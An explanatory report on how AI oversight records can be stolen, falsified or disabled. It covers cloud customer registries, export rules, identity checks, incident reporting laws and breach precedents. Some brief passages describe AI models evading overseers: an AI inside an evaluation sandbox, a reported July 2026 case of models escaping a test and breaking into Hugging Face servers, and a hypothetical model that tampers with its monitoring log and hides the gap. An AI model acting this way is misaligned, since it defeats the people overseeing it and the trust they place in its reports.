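# AI oversight systems as targets for attackers

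## What AI oversight collects and who would want it

An AI oversight system consists of the records, software, hardware and organisations through which someone outside a project checks how people build or use artificial intelligence. Governments have set up a few such systems, and researchers have proposed many more. Depending on the system, they collect customers' identities, reports of failures, copies of models, the locations of chips, or access to models that developers have not yet released. These collections are meant to reduce danger, but attackers may want to steal them, falsify them or shut them down, and how much danger that adds is an open question.

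The same question came up earlier in chemical security. From June 2007 to July 2023, any American facility that held enough of certain hazardous chemicals had to report them to the government through an online system, the Chemical Security Assessment Tool. The report covered what the site stored, how it stored it and its layout. Many facilities then had to submit an analysis of their own weak points, a security plan, and the names of people who wanted access to restricted areas, so that officials could check them against a terrorist watch list. A regulator needs all this to see where an attack would do the most harm, and an attacker would want it for the same reason.

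In January 2024 someone broke in through a flaw in a remote-access device and had access for about two days. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which ran the system, took it offline on January 26. That June, CISA (2024) told the companies that it had encrypted the files and that its investigators had found no sign of anyone copying data or getting past the device. But in an earlier notice to Congress, CISA's parent department, Homeland Security, wrote that the system was so antiquated, and gave investigators so little view of activity inside it, that the agency "cannot disprove access or exfiltration with a high degree of confidence". Grassley (2025), a senator who had been pressing the agency for answers, attached the notice to a public letter. The personal records covered 506,191 people. CISA had never had authority to collect their addresses, so it asked the companies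 to pass on the warning. The department knew of no misuse. The system still held all the files at the time of the break-in, although the companies had stopped submitting names half a year earlier.

### Five kinds of collection

AI oversight has its own versions of the chemical list. The most familiar is the customer registry, a record of who rents computing power or uses a restricted model. The company selling the service usually keeps the registry, and a government may receive part of it. Under a 2024 US proposal, summarised by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024), American cloud companies would have had to verify customers' identities before serving them (known as know-your-customer checks), report foreign customers to the Commerce Department, and report certain large AI training runs by foreigners. Data centre operators would also struggle to comply with a newer US rule without knowing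 who owns their customers. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres that use advanced chips to supply significant computing power to Chinese-owned companies have been subject to a licence requirement since November 19, 2026.

An incident database collects reports of failures, near misses and security flaws for regulators and for other developers who might repeat the mistake. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a White House executive order of June 2, 2026, ordered something similar, a clearinghouse run with AI companies and infrastructure operators to find and confirm software flaws and coordinate repairs. Until a repair reaches everyone who needs it, the entry describes a flaw that attackers can still exploit.

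Weight escrow means leaving a copy of a model's weights, or the key to that copy, with a third party under agreed conditions of release. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever copies them has the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, from the research organisation RAND (2024), explains why this makes them attractive to attackers. Training GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, reportedly cost $78 million. A thief could have run a stolen copy of such a model for less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

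Chip monitoring records where AI chips are and what they do. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes what states might collect to check one another's compliance with a treaty: activity logs from the chips, data intercepted on the links between chips, power readings from sensors in the building, and staff reports and interviews. Much of the hardware this would need does not exist yet.

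Evaluation sandboxes are closed computing environments where testers check a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour, often before its release. Under the June order, a developer may voluntarily give the US government access to a model with advanced hacking abilities for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The order provides for terms on confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk, so its drafters evidently had theft in mind.

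A change in federal vocabulary affects anyone searching for these rules. On September 29, 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or "SI", where they had written "AI". The law firm Wiley Rein explained in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that the new term covers everything that already counted as AI in federal law, and that existing statutes and regulations keep the old term. So when BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau in charge of export controls, announced a rule on "super intelligence (SI) chips", it meant ordinary AI chips and was making no claim about machines that outthink people. Usage is still mixed. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found some agencies writing "AI" in December.

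### What can fail

A custodian is whoever holds the records, keys or weights. It may be a company, agency, contractor or evaluator, and one set of records often has several custodians. For example, the reseller who signed the contract, the cloud company that owns the machines and the agency that receives the report may all hold a customer's details.

Each of those places adds to the attack surface, meaning all the points at which an intruder could try to get into a system or misuse it. In *Secure human oversight of AI*, Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025) argued that oversight itself "creates a new attack surface." Several of them work at Germany's federal cybersecurity office. Their subject is narrower than registries and escrow, covering only the people who watch an AI system while it runs and step in when it goes wrong. In their diagram of how information moves through such an arrangement,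 the oversight staff have the most connections. Users send them complaints, the AI system sends them readings, managers send them instructions, and they can correct the system or shut it down. Attackers might therefore bribe or threaten the staff as well as exploit software flaws. An intruder who takes over a staff member's role could not only read files but also alter the system or shut it down.

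The usual way to think this through in advance is to write a threat model, which sets out what needs protecting, from whom, where it is exposed and what happens if protection fails. Ditz and colleagues describe four steps. Analysts diagram how data moves, marking what needs protecting and where one party gains more power than another. They then list the threats, choose countermeasures and check the result for gaps. For a customer registry, the information worth protecting might be that a particular company has just rented ten thousand chips. It is exposed at the seller, the reseller and the agency, and on the links between them. If it leaks, a competitor learns that a large training run is about to start, and perhaps where.

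Security specialists classify failures by what the intruder destroys. One kind is a loss of confidentiality, in which secret information is exposed, as when a customer list leaks. The damage is permanent in a way that other damage is not, because the custodian cannot take back the copy, even after securing the system.

Integrity means that records stay accurate. Suppose a register shows a shipment of chips in a permitted country while the chips are running in a forbidden one. Nobody has stolen anything, but the regulator may be worse off than with no register, because it has stopped looking for the chips. A false entry can also make an honest owner look like a smuggler.

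Availability means that systems keep working. If chips must periodically renew a licence by contacting a server, the designer has to decide beforehand what they do when the server stops responding. If the chips stop, an attacker who disables one server can idle data centres in many countries, but if they keep running, the same attack switches off the oversight. Protecting one property can also weaken another. A spare copy of the records helps the system keep working, but it is one more copy to steal. RAND lists less secure extra copies among the ways thieves could reach model weights.

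### Who would attack, and with what

Ditz and colleagues expect some criminals to attack high-risk AI systems for ransom, and a service that regulated companies cannot operate without gives a blackmailer leverage. Rival companies want to know how a competitor's model works, which is distinct from wanting the model itself. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Such a method can be short enough to explain in conversation, and an inspector or tester who has seen the training code will remember some of it.

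States may want any of these things, and may also want to disable another country's systems in a conflict. A government that means to break a treaty limiting AI wants the monitoring to keep running and report no violations, a motive that is rare in ordinary computer security. Baker and colleagues therefore require verification to succeed even against a state determined to hide what it is doing. A company under inspection that has something to hide has the same motive on a smaller scale.

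Insiders already have the access that other attackers want. The specialists RAND consulted disagreed about many threats but largely agreed that insiders were a serious one. The last possible attacker is the AI itself. Ditz and colleagues raise the possibility that someone could subvert a capable AI agent, which would then try to evade its overseers. A sandbox is therefore unusual among secure systems because it must contain the model running on its machines as well as keep people out.

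An attacker's motive is a poor guide to its capabilities. These are commonly measured using RAND's five classes, called operational capacities (OC1 to OC5). RAND developed them in 2024, drawing partly on interviews with 32 experts. The definitions below condense those that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted.

| Class | People and time | Budget for the operation | Who fits |
|---|---|---|---|
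| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists; untargeted attacks by better hackers |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers; skilled groups on low-priority jobs |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, well-funded terrorists; also insiders, who have less money and far more access |
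| OC4 | A hundred specialists, a year, with state support | Up to $10 million | Many leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | A thousand specialists, several years, with infrastructure built over decades | Up to $1 billion | The few top priorities of the most capable states |

The classes describe operations, so one attacker can appear in several rows. RAND estimates that the leading states can each mount more than a hundred OC4 operations a year but reserve OC5 operations for a handful of targets. Pooling assets may therefore attract a more capable class of attack. For example, ten developers' weights stored in ten buildings are ten targets of moderate interest, but a single escrow agent holding all of them could well become a high enough priority to face a class of attack that none of the ten developers had to plan for.

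The rows above the bottom one matter too. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked specialists which attacks were feasible for which attackers, and the specialists rated several as feasible even for amateurs, including those that exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems and trouble with former employees. These attacks succeed because defenders are careless. The ratings are expert opinion, and in the 2024 exercise the experts agreed much more about the weaker attackers than about OC4 and OC5. The most dependable conclusion is therefore that a small evaluator or a neglected government database can be breached by someone with a few days and very little money.

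### What the collection adds

Critics of oversight say that it gathers scattered secrets in one place. Their most specific complaints concern the 2024 customer-identification proposal. i2Coalition (2024), a trade group of internet infrastructure companies, told the Commerce Department that the rule would expose law-abiding users to greater security risks. Its best point concerns resellers. A company that owns servers and sells through others may have no reason to hold the final customer's contact and payment details, but the proposal would have required it to get them, creating a second copy. The group also read the rule as covering people who only want to start a blog or share family photos, and argued that fines of up to $250,000 per violation would push companies to collect more than they needed. The think tank ITIF argued more briefly, in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding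 the Use of US IaaS* (2024), that creating and sharing customer information creates new risks for the customers.

The trade group's members would have borne the rule's costs, which is a reason to read its filing with some care. But Baker and colleagues, who want verification to succeed, share the worry. They warn that without restraint, verification could compromise sensitive information and "centralize information and power". The second half of that warning concerns custodians who misuse information they lawfully hold, which defences against intruders don't prevent.

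Defenders of oversight reply that most of this material exists already. Cloud companies know a good deal about their customers, and i2Coalition itself called customer information a closely guarded asset of resellers. Developers hold their own model weights and have not always kept them secure. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently without any escrow scheme being involved. Some of the chip features that verification would use are already common because they make ordinary computing more secure. Some companies in the industry also accept customer checks. BSA, a trade group for software makers, thought the checks could play an important role if the government aimed them at the most capable models.

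The two sides are partly answering different questions. Critics ask how bad a breach of the new system would be, while defenders ask how much worse off everyone would be than before the system existed. The defenders' question is better because the critics' question blames oversight for harm that a thief could have done anyway. Added risk is the harm an oversight system makes possible beyond what was possible without it. Assessing it, even without numbers, requires a closer look at what each record contains.

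The news site The Record described the chemical files as some of the country's most sensitive industrial information, while Homeland Security told Congress that much of it may be publicly available. Both can be true. If an outsider could already find out that a plant stores chlorine, the government's copy of that fact adds little, although having every plant in one searchable file saves an attacker a lot of work. Employers already held most of the half a million people's names and birth dates, but these were spread over many companies until the government put them together. The assessments of weak points are harder to excuse. Some plants would have written one anyway, but others did so only because the programme required it, so oversight created the most useful document an attacker could find about those plants.

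The programme may still have been worth the added risk, because a regulator without the list has problems too, such as not knowing about some of the plants.

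## Registries of who rents computing power and uses restricted models

The idea of making cloud companies verify the identities of customers who rent computing power for AI comes from banking, where such checks have been required for decades. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, pointed out that no American cloud company had to check who a customer was before renting out advanced AI chips. A Chinese company that could not legally buy the chips could therefore rent them, and the government might not know.

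Egan and Heim preferred checks to a ban on Chinese customers. They thought that under a ban American companies would lose business while China built its own capacity or rented elsewhere. They also argued that rented chips can be controlled more precisely than exported ones, because a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time, while an exporter cannot recall a chip it has shipped. Cloud companies also already measure how much each customer uses, because they bill by the hour. Egan and Heim concluded that this approach "does not require privacy trade-offs to be effective". That is fair for the usage figures, which companies already collect, but less convincing for the rest of the scheme, in which they would also gather information about customers, look for fraud, keep records and report anyone who matched a government profile of a high-risk customer.

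This registry would have been small, because the scheme would have covered only customers using enough computing power to train a frontier model, meaning a highly capable model that could have dangerous abilities. The government would have adjusted the threshold as training became more efficient. Nearly every entry would still have interested a competitor or a spy. Egan and Heim also mentioned a use for such checks that banks don't have. The check could stop an AI system from renting machines for itself, because no legitimate legal entity would stand behind the account.

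### The file the 2024 proposal would have created

The US government's own version, the Commerce Department's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* of January 2024, was much broader because it covered foreign customers of any size, including those on free trials. The proposal is detailed enough to follow one customer's file from beginning to end.

Suppose a small design firm in São Paulo wants to rent a server. Before opening the account, the cloud company would have had to obtain:

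- the firm's name, including every name it trades under
- its address, its country of incorporation and the places from which it would use the service
- an email address and telephone number
- its means of payment, such as a card number, account number or cryptocurrency wallet
- the names of its beneficial owners, meaning anyone who owns at least 25% of it or exercises substantial control

The owners would also have had to supply their own details. The file would also have contained internet addresses from which people used or administered the account, with the date and time of each use. Those records would have revealed more than identity, because they show when and where people work.

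The proposal exempted American customers, but a company can only find out who is American by asking everyone. So it required companies to collect identifying information from every potential customer and make reasonable efforts to check any claim to be American. They would then have to keep records only on foreign customers.

The cloud company, or the foreign reseller that dealt with the customer, would have checked the customer's identity using documents, other methods or both. If it relied on a passport, it would have had to keep "a copy or description" of it. A scanned copy could help a thief impersonate the passport's owner. A note that an employee saw a valid passport on a certain day would be of little use to a thief and may still satisfy an inspector. Companies would also have had to plan for customers "whose information may have been compromised", so the drafters evidently expected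 some of these files to leak.

The files would have stayed with the companies. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the department estimated that the rule would directly affect about 25 core providers, but its upper estimate also included almost 2,000 resellers. A reseller with a dozen employees may lack the serious security team that the largest cloud companies have, and RAND's weakest class of attacker could plausibly breach it. Spreading the files across many companies limits what one break-in can expose, but these smaller collections would probably be easier to breach than a single large one.

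The government would have received much less information than the companies held. Each American provider would have had to certify its compliance every year, and to report within 15 days if it learned of a transaction in which a foreigner could train a large AI model with potential for malicious hacking. Officials investigating foreign misuse could have inspected the programme, and one stated purpose of the rule was to make it easier for law enforcement to request customer records. An intruder in the department's systems would therefore not have found a list of every foreigner renting a server, but might have found the reports on large training runs, which would probably be the most valuable part of the data to a rival developer or a foreign intelligence service.

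Inside the companies, the proposal limited access to employees with a need to know and called for encryption or other protection. Companies had to keep the records for at least two years after the customer closed the account or last used it. The proposal set no maximum, so a cautious company could have kept the São Paulo firm's card number and its owners' addresses long after the firm had left.

Morrison Foerster describes an exemption from many of these requirements for companies that ran an approved programme to detect and deter abuse of their services. An exempt company might collect less information about who its customers were and instead monitor what they did, although this monitoring also produces sensitive records.

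The department had not made the rule final by March 2025. The rule was based on two executive orders, one from President Trump's first term and President Biden's order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025. The department's November 2026 rule amends the export-control regulations, a different part of the federal code, so it did not revive the proposal.

### Who owns the customer

The November rule addresses customers' identities indirectly, through the sale of chips. Previously, the export-control regulations did not cover renting computing power. The bureau in charge had said so in 2009 and again in 2014, as Wiley Rein recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre operator in Malaysia could serve a Chinese company without asking who owned the company.

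A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. The São Paulo firm would rent far less than that. The rule is much closer to Egan and Heim's idea than the 2024 proposal was.

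An operator has to keep continuous records to stay under the threshold. Morrison Foerster explains that the limit can apply to several data centres together if they are networked to work as one. A change of use after delivery also counts, even if the operator took no part in the original sale. An operator therefore needs a running total for all such customers across its linked sites, and has to notice if a Chinese group buys one of its existing customers. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops, are exempt, so an operator that relies on the exemption also needs some evidence of what its customer runs.

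Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), data centres, foreign chip factories and chip exporters must investigate their customers thoroughly and find out whether anyone from the listed countries owns or controls them, even through other companies. A seller cannot defend itself by saying it didn't ask, because "knowledge" in export law includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness from deliberate ignorance. Its best protection is a record of its inquiries. The export regulations have also long required companies to keep transaction records for five years and produce them on request.

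Operators that already provided this much computing power to Chinese companies must obtain a licence by February 17, 2027 to continue. A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. American-headquartered companies are exempt from that part if the government receives the required reports, which are due monthly according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Exempt American cloud companies must still check for Chinese customers.

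Every data centre in Singapore will have to audit its clients' ownership to make sure that they are not shell companies or subsidiaries of Chinese parents, according to *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026). Such an audit can reveal information that private companies rarely publish, such as who their investors are. But it is only as reliable as the documents that clients provide. A company set up to hide its Chinese parent will provide documents that don't reveal the parent, so the registry will be wrong about the customers regulators most want to find.

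The public can comment on the rule until January 19, 2027, so some of these duties may change.

### Nvidia's customer lists

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips in question, had begun to vet its customers' customers before the rule appeared. By July 2026 it had more than halved the list of Asian companies it allowed to buy AI chips (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia builds a white list*). In early November it was telling data centre partners to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies, according to a Financial Times report relayed in *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026). Nvidia also tracks the chips themselves through a monitoring programme, which *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* (Tom's Hardware) described as a condition of official partner status.

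Nvidia now reportedly requires neoclouds, companies whose main business is renting out AI chips, to provide a list of their customers and each customer's capacity needs before it allocates any chips. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) relayed this claim from the technology news site The Information. Nvidia declined to comment and has not published the requirement, so the claim rests on a single news report.

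Export control is probably only part of the motive. Nvidia can reportedly also take chips back if the data centre they were meant for runs late, which is unrelated to China. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has always paid close attention to which cloud companies get chips. The Information's *Unpacking the Mystery of Getting Chip Allocation From Nvidia* predicted that these decisions would become more important as worries grew about a glut next year. A seller worried about a glut wants to know whether its orders reflect real customer demand.

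If the report is right, Nvidia now holds a forecast of AI companies' computing needs across many neoclouds, which the 2024 proposal would not have created. Each neocloud already knew its own part, but someone who stole the combined list could estimate which developers were preparing large training runs and see which neoclouds depended on one or two customers. Stock traders would also pay for advance notice of who was about to rent less. Shares in CoreWeave, a large neocloud, fell by almost 20% in the second half of November, after the new rule, and those of its competitor Nebius fell by almost 27%.

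Nvidia is well defended and already protects secrets more valuable than its list of neoclouds' customers. The lack of public rules for that list is more worrying than the risk of theft. The Commerce Department's proposal specified who could see a file and how long a company had to keep it, and outsiders could object to the proposal before it took effect. A neocloud's customers may not know that Nvidia has their names, and Nvidia, which also invests in the industry, may use the information to decide which neoclouds get chips.

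### Identity checks at the AI companies

AI companies have started registries of their own, because a model that can find security flaws is useful to both defenders and attackers. In February 2026 OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, which lets security professionals who verify their identity use its models for defensive work that the ordinary safeguards might block. In April OpenAI said it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. The same month, Anthropic began to require identity checks for certain uses, asking for a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie.

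Both companies use the same vendor, Persona, which verifies identities for many other businesses. Anthropic tells users that Persona holds the ID and selfie outside Anthropic's own systems, while Anthropic decides how long Persona keeps them and can look at the records when needed, such as to review an appeal. A serious break-in at Persona could affect customers of both AI companies, depending on how well it separates their data. Still, a vendor that specializes in identity checks may protect passports better than two AI companies that each build a system from scratch.

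A leak from OpenAI's programme would expose members' identity documents and also reveal that they look for flaws in software and have a tool that others cannot use. An attacker could use the list to choose whom to deceive, bribe or threaten, or whose account to take over. If the list included employers' names, it would also show which organisations had people doing this work. Some members surely mention the work on their professional profiles already, so the added risk falls mostly on those who don't.

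### What happened to similar records

The worst precedent is the theft of records on people the US government vetted for positions of trust. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, which then ran most federal background checks, discovered that intruders had copied the investigation records of 21.5 million people. About 19.7 million of them had applied for a clearance or another vetted position, and most of the rest were their spouses or partners. The forms covered foreign contacts, debts, drug use and mental health treatment. The intruders also took 5.6 million people's fingerprints and, in a related theft, the personnel records of 4.2 million current and former employees. A congressional investigation in 2016 found that the intruders had entered in May 2014 with a contractor's stolen password and remained until April 2015.

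The agency's director resigned, and the Defense Department later took over the investigations. American officials suspected China. The Washington Post reported that the CIA withdrew some officers from the embassy in Beijing as a precaution. The CIA kept its own staff's records elsewhere, but the theft could still endanger them, because someone could compare the stolen State Department records with the people working at the embassy and look for anyone missing from the records.

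Nearly all of that harm counts as added risk, because before the vetting no single file contained a person's debts, foreign friends and psychiatric history. No AI registry collects anything comparable. OpenAI's programme resembles the personnel office only in that each keeps a central record of the people it trusts with something dangerous.

Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, is a closer parallel to the cloud proposals because financial law requires it to identify its customers. In May 2025 it disclosed that criminals had bribed overseas customer support workers to copy records from its systems. The theft began in late December 2024 and affected 69,461 people. The criminals obtained names, addresses, images of identity documents, account balances and transaction histories, but no passwords or keys to customers' money. They wanted to pose as Coinbase and trick customers into sending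 them cryptocurrency. They also demanded $20 million from Coinbase to keep quiet. Coinbase refused and offered the same sum as a reward for information leading to their arrest. It estimated that the breach would cost $180 million to $400 million in total.

A rule like the one in the 2024 proposal, which limited access to employees with a need to know, might not have stopped this, because support staff need to see customers' accounts. It could have reduced the number of accounts each worker could open, or the number of workers who could see an identity document. The law also accounts for only part of the damage. Coinbase would have known its customers' balances without any identity rule, and the criminals could tell from the balances whom to call.

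Some users of Discord, a chat service, had to prove their age. If the automatic check got it wrong, they could appeal by sending a photo of an ID. In October 2025 Discord announced that intruders had got into a customer support system run through an outside company, and that they may have seen the ID photos of about 70,000 users. The intruders claimed to have more than 2 million photos and to have had access for 58 hours. Discord called their figures false and part of an extortion attempt, and refused to pay.

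The two counts use different units, since one person may send several photographs, but that can hardly explain a thirtyfold difference. The intruders had an obvious reason to exaggerate, and Discord had a reason to keep the number low. Discord's count is the better one to use because the company would face regulators if it lied, but it is not an independent finding. The source of the breach is also disputed. Discord named the support company 5CA, which replied that nobody had hacked its systems and that it had handled no government IDs for Discord. When a company, its vendor and the vendor's tools all handle the same record, users may never find out who lost it.

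These photographs existed only because of the age checks. Discord could have deleted each one after deciding the appeal, as it said it did in its main age-check process. But the appeals went through ordinary support tickets, which tend to stay on file. The case shows that a sensible deletion rule can miss the exceptions, where people send the most revealing documents.

Persona's own incident, in February 2026, was less serious than some headlines suggested. Researchers found nearly 2,500 of its files open to the internet on a server meant for government work. The files contained code for Persona's website, including descriptions of checks the company can run, such as comparing a face with watch lists. The researchers did not report finding customer records, and Persona said no personal data had been exposed. Discord, which had tried Persona for age checks in Britain, said the trial was over.

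The files held only code, so the incident should not count as a leak of identity documents. It is still weak evidence about how carefully Persona manages its files. Such code reaches users' browsers anyway, in a less readable form, but a company that stores passports for two leading AI developers should know which of its files are public. Most users also learned more about what happens to their photographs from those files than from Persona.

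### The shutdown of June 2026

The best argument for a registry is what happened to Anthropic, which did not have one. On June 12, 2026, it turned off two of its models for everyone after receiving a US order. It could not comply more selectively because it had no way to tell users' nationalities. The order remained in force until June 30.

Everyone whose work depended on those models lost access to them, regardless of nationality. None of the breaches above took a service away from all its users. Egan and Heim had argued for customer checks partly because they allow precise restrictions. Here, without the necessary information about users, a restriction meant for some people applied to everyone. A developer that cannot tell its users apart may also hesitate to shut off a model in a real emergency because of how many people it would affect.

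It is less clear what kind of registry would have helped. Email addresses and credit cards do not establish nationality, nor do ordinary American driving licences, which many foreign residents carry. Anthropic would have needed passports or an equivalent. Many people also use its models through an employer's account, and the employer may know their citizenship, but Anthropic does not even know their names. The records in the 2024 proposal would not have solved this, because they covered the account's holder and owners but not the staff who used it. A registry that fully met the requirements of the June order would have needed proof of citizenship from every user, a far larger collection than the one Discord's intruders claimed to have.

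The case for checking the users of a few restricted models is much stronger. OpenAI's programme already does something like this for security work, covering thousands of people rather than the whole public. In an emergency, a developer with such a list could keep serving the hospitals or software companies whose staff it had verified. A breach of the list would affect only the people on it. The developer might not need to store identity documents if users can prove a single fact, such as citizenship, without handing them over.

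The harms also differ in how long they last. An outage ends when the model comes back, and customers can use a competitor's model in the meantime. A person can replace a leaked passport, with some trouble, but not a face or a fingerprint. But the outage was certain to hurt every user of those models, while a well-run registry may never leak.

Since the November rule, sellers of Nvidia chips have told neoclouds that they will supply nothing if any of the capacity goes to Chinese companies, according to a CNBC report relayed in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). The rule itself allows up to 12 million units without a licence. The report gave no reason for the stricter policy, but a seller that cannot verify how much Chinese customers will use, or who owns them, can stay safe by refusing them all.

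## Incident databases and confidential safety reports

The theft of an AI failure report can be more damaging than the theft of a customer registry, which reveals information about people and business plans, because the report may describe a weakness that attackers can still exploit. Most collections of AI incidents contain no secret information of this kind because they are already public. The AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, gathers accounts of harm involving AI systems, mostly from the press, and its editors review public submissions. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically identifies incidents in news articles. An intruder would find little in either that isn't available through a web search.

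Tampering with a public incident database would do more harm than stealing from it, because researchers and officials count the entries to see which failures are becoming more common. The counts may also gain official weight, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) noted that the EU wants its own incident reporting to fit with the OECD's monitor. Anyone who doubts an entry can read the news story behind it, but outsiders cannot check the confidential reports that developers send to authorities. Those reports are also more likely to contain something worth stealing.

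### What developers have to report

| Rules | What a developer must report | Deadline | Recipient | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, where a high-risk AI system is responsible | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure | National market surveillance authority | Main high-risk rules postponed, mostly to December 2027 |
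| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | The same harms from the most capable general-purpose models, plus serious security breaches such as theft of weights | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a security breach; 2 for infrastructure | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Voluntary code; the legal duty behind it has applied since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic harm; death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control; a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; a police or safety agency in urgent cases | In force since January 2026 |
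| New York's RAISE Act | Nearly the same list as California's | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

The reporting duty in Article 73 has little to apply to yet, because EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone the main requirements for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) presented the duty as a way to detect risks early, and the law firm Latham & Watkins had expected the final guidance to apply from August 2, 2026. The reporting duty for developers of the most capable general-purpose models already applies. The AI Act requires only that they report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the code sets deadlines for companies that sign it.

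New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and, on March 27, 2026, signed amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) identifies the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents as one of the main remaining differences. The 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has happened, or knows enough to reasonably believe so. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and in November set up a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has also passed incident reporting requirements, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

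The two state laws require a developer to report the theft of a model's weights only if someone dies or is injured as a result. A foreign intelligence service could therefore steal a developer's best model without the developer having to report it to either state. Under the EU code, the developer would have to tell the AI Office within five days.

California's reporting threshold has already excluded one serious case. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A state official told a hearing in August that this "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Lawyers at LawAI, a legal research institute, concluded that three of California's four categories did not apply and were unsure about the fourth, which covers deception of the developer. They also thought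 governments would want to hear about such incidents before mass harm occurred. OpenAI disclosed the incident itself. It then asked California to extend the law to models still in training or testing (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

California's file of incident reports therefore probably contains little. Large developers must also send summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of models, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. A spy might prefer these summaries, because companies often run models internally before releasing them, so a summary could show what an unreleased model can do.

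### Who may read the reports

Both states exempt the reports from public-records requests. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) describes this in its headline as keeping the reports from the public. The exemption prevents journalists and rival companies from getting the reports through these requests, but it doesn't stop an intruder from stealing them.

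Protection against intruders depends on other provisions, which are uneven. Under SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, California's office must protect reports about internal use from unauthorised access and show them only to staff "with a specific need to know". The statute sets no equivalent rule for other incident reports. Officials may also pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but they must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, national security and the developer's cybersecurity. According to IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry, New York's office may weigh the same risks but does not have to.

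Every agency that receives a copy of a confidential safety report must keep it secure. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposed sending these reports between states through a platform that financial regulators already use. That would be safer than having each of the fifty states improvise its own arrangement. But it would also give many more officials access to the reports than the developer originally told, and a state with a small technology budget might be the easiest place to steal them.

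EU law is stricter on this point. Article 78 of the AI Act requires authorities to request only the data they strictly need, protect it with adequate cybersecurity, and delete it once they no longer need it.

### One report from discovery to repair

Suppose a developer finds on a Monday that its newest model, while writing software for customers, has sometimes interfered with the log that staff use to monitor it and then concealed the gap. Nobody has been hurt. An engineer writes an internal ticket with examples and instructions for reproducing the behaviour, which colleagues need in order to fix it. On Wednesday the company's lawyers decide that this is probably a critical safety incident. The company would have until Saturday to report it under New York's rules, and until the middle of the third week under California's.

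The first report can be short. Both states ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. An attacker who read this report would learn that a weakness existed, but not how to trigger it. In the third week the engineers find the cause, and the company sends the state an amended report that explains it. The company releases a corrected model in the sixth week, and the last large customer stops using the old version in the tenth week.

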